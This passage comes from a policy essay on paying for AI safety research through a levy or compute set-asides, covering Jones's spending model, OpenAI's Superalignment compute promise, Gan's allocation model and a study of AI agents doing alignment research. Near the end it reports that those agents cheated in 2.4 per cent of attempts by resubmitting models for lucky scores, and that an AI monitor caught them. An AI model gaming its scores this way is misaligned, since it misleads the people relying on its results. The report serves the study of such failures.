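| Second $10 million | $20 million | $45 million |
| Third $10 million | $12 million | $35 million |
| Fourth $10 million | $8 million | $25 million |
| Fifth $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |

Allocating the money according to expected harm prevents $75 million of harm from biological misuse and $60 million from cyberattacks, or $135 million in total. A fund that always chose the most valuable next project would spend $40 million on preventing cyberattacks and $20 million on preventing biological misuse, preventing $215 million of harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators to reason in the same way.

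Nobody has reliable figures for such a table. If research on biological misuse were three times as effective as the table assumes, the best split would be $30 million each. Estimates for rare disasters could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three, and each group of researchers has a reason to be optimistic about its own field.

Dividing the money into fixed shares, as Britain does with its gambling levy, avoids the need for estimates. Researchers can plan around a fixed share, and a small field can train people before it has results to show. But the shares reflect the concerns people had when they set them, and AI hazards change quickly.

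Open competition funds the best proposals, whatever hazard they address. It tends to favour fields that already have many researchers, because those researchers submit more and better applications. A neglected hazard could receive nothing only because nobody yet knows how to write a good proposal about it.

A reasonable compromise is to guarantee each hazard a small share and spend the rest where it seems most useful. With $500 million and five hazards, the fund might reserve $50 million for each and leave the other $250 million unassigned. The fund should be able to carry unspent money forward.

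### Grants and research attention

Existing funding offers little guidance, because grants and research papers are distributed very differently across subjects. Of the $764 million in 79 publicly recorded grants up to June 2026, only about $1 million was specifically for interpretability. Yet papers on mechanistic interpretability and related methods rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers per dollar of grants as the average subject. Governance received more money than its number of papers would suggest. Tests of what models can do and how they behave received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025.

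The gap is partly due to how the money is counted. AI companies do a lot of interpretability research themselves, and a general grant to a research group may pay for more of it without mentioning the subject. The grant total leaves out the $50 million that Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised from investors. More than half of the money counted as testing consists of the budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, which also do other work.

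Even an accurate comparison of paper counts would not show that interpretability needs 37 times as much money, because some studies cost far more than others. A researcher can study a small model cheaply, while testing whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory requires staff, equipment and volunteers. A gap this large is a good reason to ask researchers what they can't afford to do, but the number of papers should not determine the budget.

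### Who should decide

Kapelko would let the companies in the fund vote on its grants or delegate their votes to experts, and would make every payment and decision public. Publishing these records would make favouritism easier to spot, but the companies that pay for the research should not control what counts as safety research.

Choosing between hazards also differs from choosing between projects because it requires deciding whether to give more weight to a small chance of catastrophe or to frequent, smaller harms. That is a question of values, on which scientists have no special authority. A government could set the guaranteed shares after public consultation and review them every two or three years.

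A board could then divide the open part of the fund and approve the projects. It would need specialists in machine learning, computer security and biology, someone who studies fraud or discrimination, and an economist or statistician to question optimistic estimates. At least one member should come from outside AI safety, because people inside a small field tend to share its assumptions. Developers should tell the board what they already fund, so that it doesn't fund the same work, but they should not vote.

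## How much to raise, in money or in compute

The $500 million levy in the earlier examples was a round number. The right amount depends on how dangerous AI is and how much research can reduce the danger. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to estimate it from the value governments put on a human life, and concluded that the United States should probably spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Other proposals ask developers to set aside a share of their compute instead of paying money.

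### What avoiding a catastrophe is worth

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same figure to AI. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP (the economy's total output) per person, about $86,000. If the danger is spread over two decades, it could justify spending about $5,000 per person each year, which Jones puts at 5 per cent of GDP.

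Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. The calculation counts only people alive today, so anyone who cares about future generations should be willing to pay more.

The $100,000 is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. If 20 years of research removed only a tenth of it, the research would be worth $10,000 per person, or about 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones therefore built a model that includes the effectiveness of spending. Its main equation is:

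*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the best share of GDP to spend, and *δ* is the risk of extinction. The value of a person's remaining life is *v*, measured in years of average consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth. The effectiveness of spending is *η*, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η* and 1 per cent for *δ*, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the best share is about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

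In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8 per cent by assuming that spending is ten times as effective and the risk is a tenth as large. The result depends only on the product of the two, and nobody has measured either.

### What the simulations found

To get more exact answers, Jones had to assume how quickly the risk falls as spending grows. If *g* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

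*δ*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)ᵍ)

The model begins with a starting risk, *δ*₀, of which research could remove at most a share *φ*. Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate a fraction *ξ* of that removable part. In the central case, *δ*₀ is 1 per cent, *φ* and *ξ* are both 0.5, and the danger arrives after ten years. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for those ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

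Because these inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, the time available from 5 to 20 years, *φ* from 0 to 1 and *ξ* from 0 to 0.99.

| Assumptions | Average best share of GDP | Runs in which the best spending was zero | Runs in which it was at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk of 0–2%, counting only people alive today | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
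| The same risk, also counting future people equal in number to today's population | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Starting risk of 0–10%, counting only people alive today | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The zeros come from runs in which the risk is small, research can't do much about it, or both. In the central case, the best amount to spend is zero if spending a full year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15 per cent of the removable risk. More effective research doesn't always justify a bigger budget. The best share rises from 7.2 to 15.8 per cent as *ξ* goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then falls to 12.5 per cent at 0.8, because less money is needed to eliminate most of the removable risk.

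These shares look too high by the standard of Jones's own opening calculation. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. Including the cost of all ten years would reduce the best spending in the central case to zero. It would also raise the starting risk needed to justify spending 8.3 per cent of GDP from 0.5 per cent to 5 per cent.

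Large spending could still be worthwhile, because many experts think the risk is well above 1 per cent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. But the case for large spending would then rest on that survey, and the simulations would add little.

### Nobody knows what the money would buy

The simulations use values of *ξ* that range from useless to almost completely effective, which fairly reflects what is known. Jones lists the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that the costs of fighting COVID-19 were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Lashkari also doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions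 about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both.

One way around the problem is to calculate how much a budget would have to reduce risk to justify its cost. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for a year costs about $860 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.0086 percentage points. A levy of $500 million costs about $1.50 per American, so it would only have to lower the chance by about one in 7 million.

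No study could detect an effect that small, so the calculation cannot prove that a $500 million levy would work. It does mean that anyone who opposes the levy on the grounds that AI is unlikely to kill everyone has to believe that the risk is tiny or the research is almost useless. To justify spending 1 per cent of GDP, the research would have to achieve about 600 times as much.

### One per cent of GDP as a levy

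In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times the most that philanthropists are likely to commit to AI safety in 2026. The table shows what levies at different rates would raise from the imaginary industry described earlier, whose ten frontier developers have $125 billion in revenue.

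| Levy on AI revenue | Money raised | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $500 million | 0.0016% |
| 5% | $6.25 billion | 0.02% |
| 100% | $125 billion | 0.4% |
| 248% | $310 billion | 1% |

Taking all of these companies' revenue would raise less than half of 1 per cent of GDP. For a 10 per cent levy to raise the full amount, AI revenue would have to grow 25-fold, to $3.1 trillion, which would take almost five years even if it doubled every year. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, but that doesn't help much, because raising $310 billion from the imaginary industry's $400 billion of chip purchases would take a tax of 78 per cent.

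A levy that large would also slow AI development sharply, whatever researchers did with the money. Lashkari put all AI investment at about 1 per cent of American GDP, so the levy would have taken roughly a dollar for every dollar that companies invested. A government that wants to slow AI, as some people would like, should decide to do so openly, not as a side effect of funding research.

If the right amount is 1 per cent of GDP, most of it would have to come from general taxation, which normally pays for benefits that go to everyone. Lashkari cites a 2023 estimate by Busch and Hsu that the United States already spends 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on limiting climate change. An industry levy can pay for a research programme of a few hundred million or a few billion dollars. It can also pay for finding out how well such research works, which would show whether a government should spend more.

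### Promises of compute

Some of the most ambitious promises and proposals would set aside a share of a developer's resources for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team was supposed to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, but OpenAI disbanded it less than a year later.

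Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed about six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team. All of them said the team never received close to 20 per cent. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous and some may have been unhappy with the company, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, also said publicly that it had struggled to get compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

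The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of the company's total, because the promise covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If a company's compute doubles every six months, it grows 256-fold in four years, and 20 per cent of the original amount becomes less than 0.1 per cent of the total. A compute levy should therefore be a percentage of what the developer uses each month or quarter.

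In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That would be a large change. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Budgets also include salaries, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but the agreement sets aside no compute for safety research.

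Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a levy of 1 per cent of this spending would raise about $220 million a year. The spending had quadrupled in a year, and a percentage levy would keep up with such growth without a new law.

Enforcing the charge would be difficult. A cloud company can usually tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but not whether an experiment is for safety or capability. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool rather than planning it by type of work. Its 6 per cent estimate relied on staff labelling their work as best they could. A developer could avoid this problem by giving the compute to outside researchers the fund chooses, but would have to let them run experiments on its systems.

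### Who should give up the compute

Giving safety researchers more compute leaves less for other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines which uses should get less. In the model, a developer starts out using 50 per cent of its compute for capability research (making AI more powerful), 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from being able to automate programming to outperforming the best human experts, and the danger is that people permanently lose control of it.

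The model adds up the risk over the 18 months into a total hazard, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Part of the hazard builds up with every month that a powerful AI model is in use, and part comes with each increase in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later hazard by the same proportion. The regulator wants to make *H* as small as possible without reducing the value customers get from AI services over those 18 months by more than 11.5 per cent, or delaying any level of capability by more than a year.

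Taking compute from customers worsens their service for a while without delaying anything, whereas taking it from capability research slows the whole project and gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous step. In Gan's main case, a unit of compute taken from capability research therefore reduces the hazard by 25 per cent more than a unit taken from customers. But slowing the project also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research releases when it finishes. How much customers lose from this delay depends on how much of the released compute they can use.

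The answer changes when customers' share of compute after the 18 months reaches 63.5 per cent. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of customers' share. The best constant policy gives them 35.2 per cent during the 18 months, and finishing is worth waiting for if it would improve the service by more than about 34 per cent. An improvement of that size requires a share of 35.2 × 1.34², or roughly 63.5 per cent.

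If customers could use all the released compute, their share would rise from 45 to 95 per cent and the service would improve by 64 per cent. Delay would then cause a large loss, so the compute for safety research should come from customers' share. If customers could use no more than 45 per cent, the service would improve by only 13 per cent, and some of the compute should come from capability research too.

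The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. It rises above 100 per cent, meaning capability research should always contribute, if extra compute loses its value to customers faster than the square root implies or if capability research uses more than 64 per cent of the compute at the start. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from this that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share for capability research could be below 64 per cent.

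### Why safety research should come early

The model's other main result is about timing. The first row of the table shows the starting point, with no change in policy. The policies in the other three rows each cost customers the same total amount, and none slows capability research.

| Safety research's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
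| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Adjusted in twelve stages, starting above a third and falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Early research does more good because its findings reduce the danger for longer. Over an 18-month period, a discovery that halves the danger applies for 15 months if it is made in the third month, but for only three if it is made in the fifteenth. Giving safety research a large share of compute early also takes less away from customers, because the developer has less compute at the start and its models are weaker.

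The opposite argument is that researchers learn more from powerful models, so they should save their compute until those models exist. In Gan's model, saving compute is better only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the 18 months.

The fall from 75 to 51 per cent is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan took the 75 per cent, the 18 months and the limit on delay from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the 50/5/45 split to illustrate the problem. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, the same policy lowers it to 14 per cent. This second result doesn't independently confirm the first, because in the model the policy cuts the total hazard by about 49 per cent in both cases.

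That 49 per cent depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan, like Jones, had to assume. Gan's assumption is based on a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75 to 40 per cent, not on an experiment. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the probability would be 97.9 per cent with no change in policy and 96.8 per cent with almost 15 per cent of compute going to safety.

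The argument for starting early assumes only that safety knowledge lasts and that the danger grows with capability, so it is more reliable than the percentages. The threshold is less reliable because it also depends on how customers value the service and how much a loss of compute slows capability research.

Gan's policies are also much larger than a typical research levy. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 per cent would cost a company that spends as much on compute as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026 about $2.2 billion a year. That is more than four times the $500 million that the levy would raise from the whole imaginary industry.

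### Can the field use more money?

In Jones's model, a dollar is equally easy to spend whether the budget is $1 billion or $300 billion, but in practice a research field needs people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) puts the cost of an experienced AI safety researcher at $150 an hour. At that rate and 1,800 hours a year, $310 billion would pay for more than a million of them. The 28 experienced researchers recruited for the study had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The largest funder already says it can't find enough people to start projects or assess grants.

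AI may ease the shortage for some kinds of research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, try to fix ten common failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

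The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a separate test that the agents had not been trying to improve on. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a team of five would have spent about $130 in that time, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

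The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the humans had only one attempt and could not see how their method performed. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests they needed little guidance on problems of this kind.

In another experiment, agents built on a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, raised the safety score of an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent in about 60 hours. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent.

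All of this work had a score to improve. An undiscovered failure has no test, and one that appears only after an AI system has worked for several days is slow and expensive to test. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found these cases by having an AI monitor scan the record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning, and then having Opus 4.8 review the suspicious ones in full. On questions that people can't check, a wrong or dishonest answer could pass unnoticed. In the TASTE experiments, AI models also did poorly at judging which safety proposals were worth pursuing.

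A fund could therefore spend more on measurable problems fairly quickly. $100 million would buy 25 million hours of work by AI agents at $4 an hour, or about 670,000 hours by human researchers. But people still have to design the tests and check the results. The study produced 1,601 methods, and an expert who spent an hour on each would need most of a year to review them.

Developers also have a commercial reason to do much of this cheap, measurable work themselves. A levy would probably add more by paying people to discover new failures, build tests that developers don't control, and study problems that have no score. Experienced researchers are hardest to replace in those areas.

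### Raising the amount gradually

A levy that starts small and grows gives the field time to train people. Britain's gambling levy did not start small, and its research budget arrived faster than researchers could use it. A gradual start also avoids a large unspent balance that a government might be tempted to take, and it lets the fund's managers learn which research works before they spend more. Companies can plan for the cost if the law sets out the schedule in advance.

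Raising the rate is a poor way to do this in a fast-growing industry. Suppose the imaginary industry's revenue doubles every year. The table compares a rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points a year with a budget that rises by $125 million a year.

| Year | AI revenue | Rising rate | Money raised | Rising budget | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 billion | 0.1% | $125 million | $125 million | 0.1% |
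| 2 | $250 billion | 0.2% | $500 million | $250 million | 0.1% |
| 3 | $500 billion | 0.3% | $1.5 billion | $375 million | 0.075% |
| 4 | $1 trillion | 0.4% | $4 billion | $500 million | 0.05% |

The rising rate produces 32 times as much money in the fourth year as in the first, so the increase is not gradual. A better method is to set a rising budget and calculate the rate from it each year. The law could also allow each increase only if the fund received enough good proposals the year before. An outside reviewer should judge this, because the fund's managers would have a reason to lower their standards.

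However, a slow start may miss the period when research matters most. If the dangerous stage lasts 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, a four-year schedule could still be in its second year when it ends. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, an older model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, compared the best spending schedule with a constant one. If AI that matches people at most tasks was likely by about 2030, the best schedule did at least 12 to 39 per cent better, depending on how hard the safety problem was. If it was likely only by about 2050, the advantage was 2 to 12 per cent. The model's results generally favoured faster spending, although it handled research by other groups poorly.

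Compute can increase faster than grants, because existing researchers and AI agents can use it straight away. A government could require developers to provide a substantial share of compute from the first year, while the budget for salaries and training grows more slowly. It could also commit money early to work that takes years, such as PhD places, even if most of the spending comes later.
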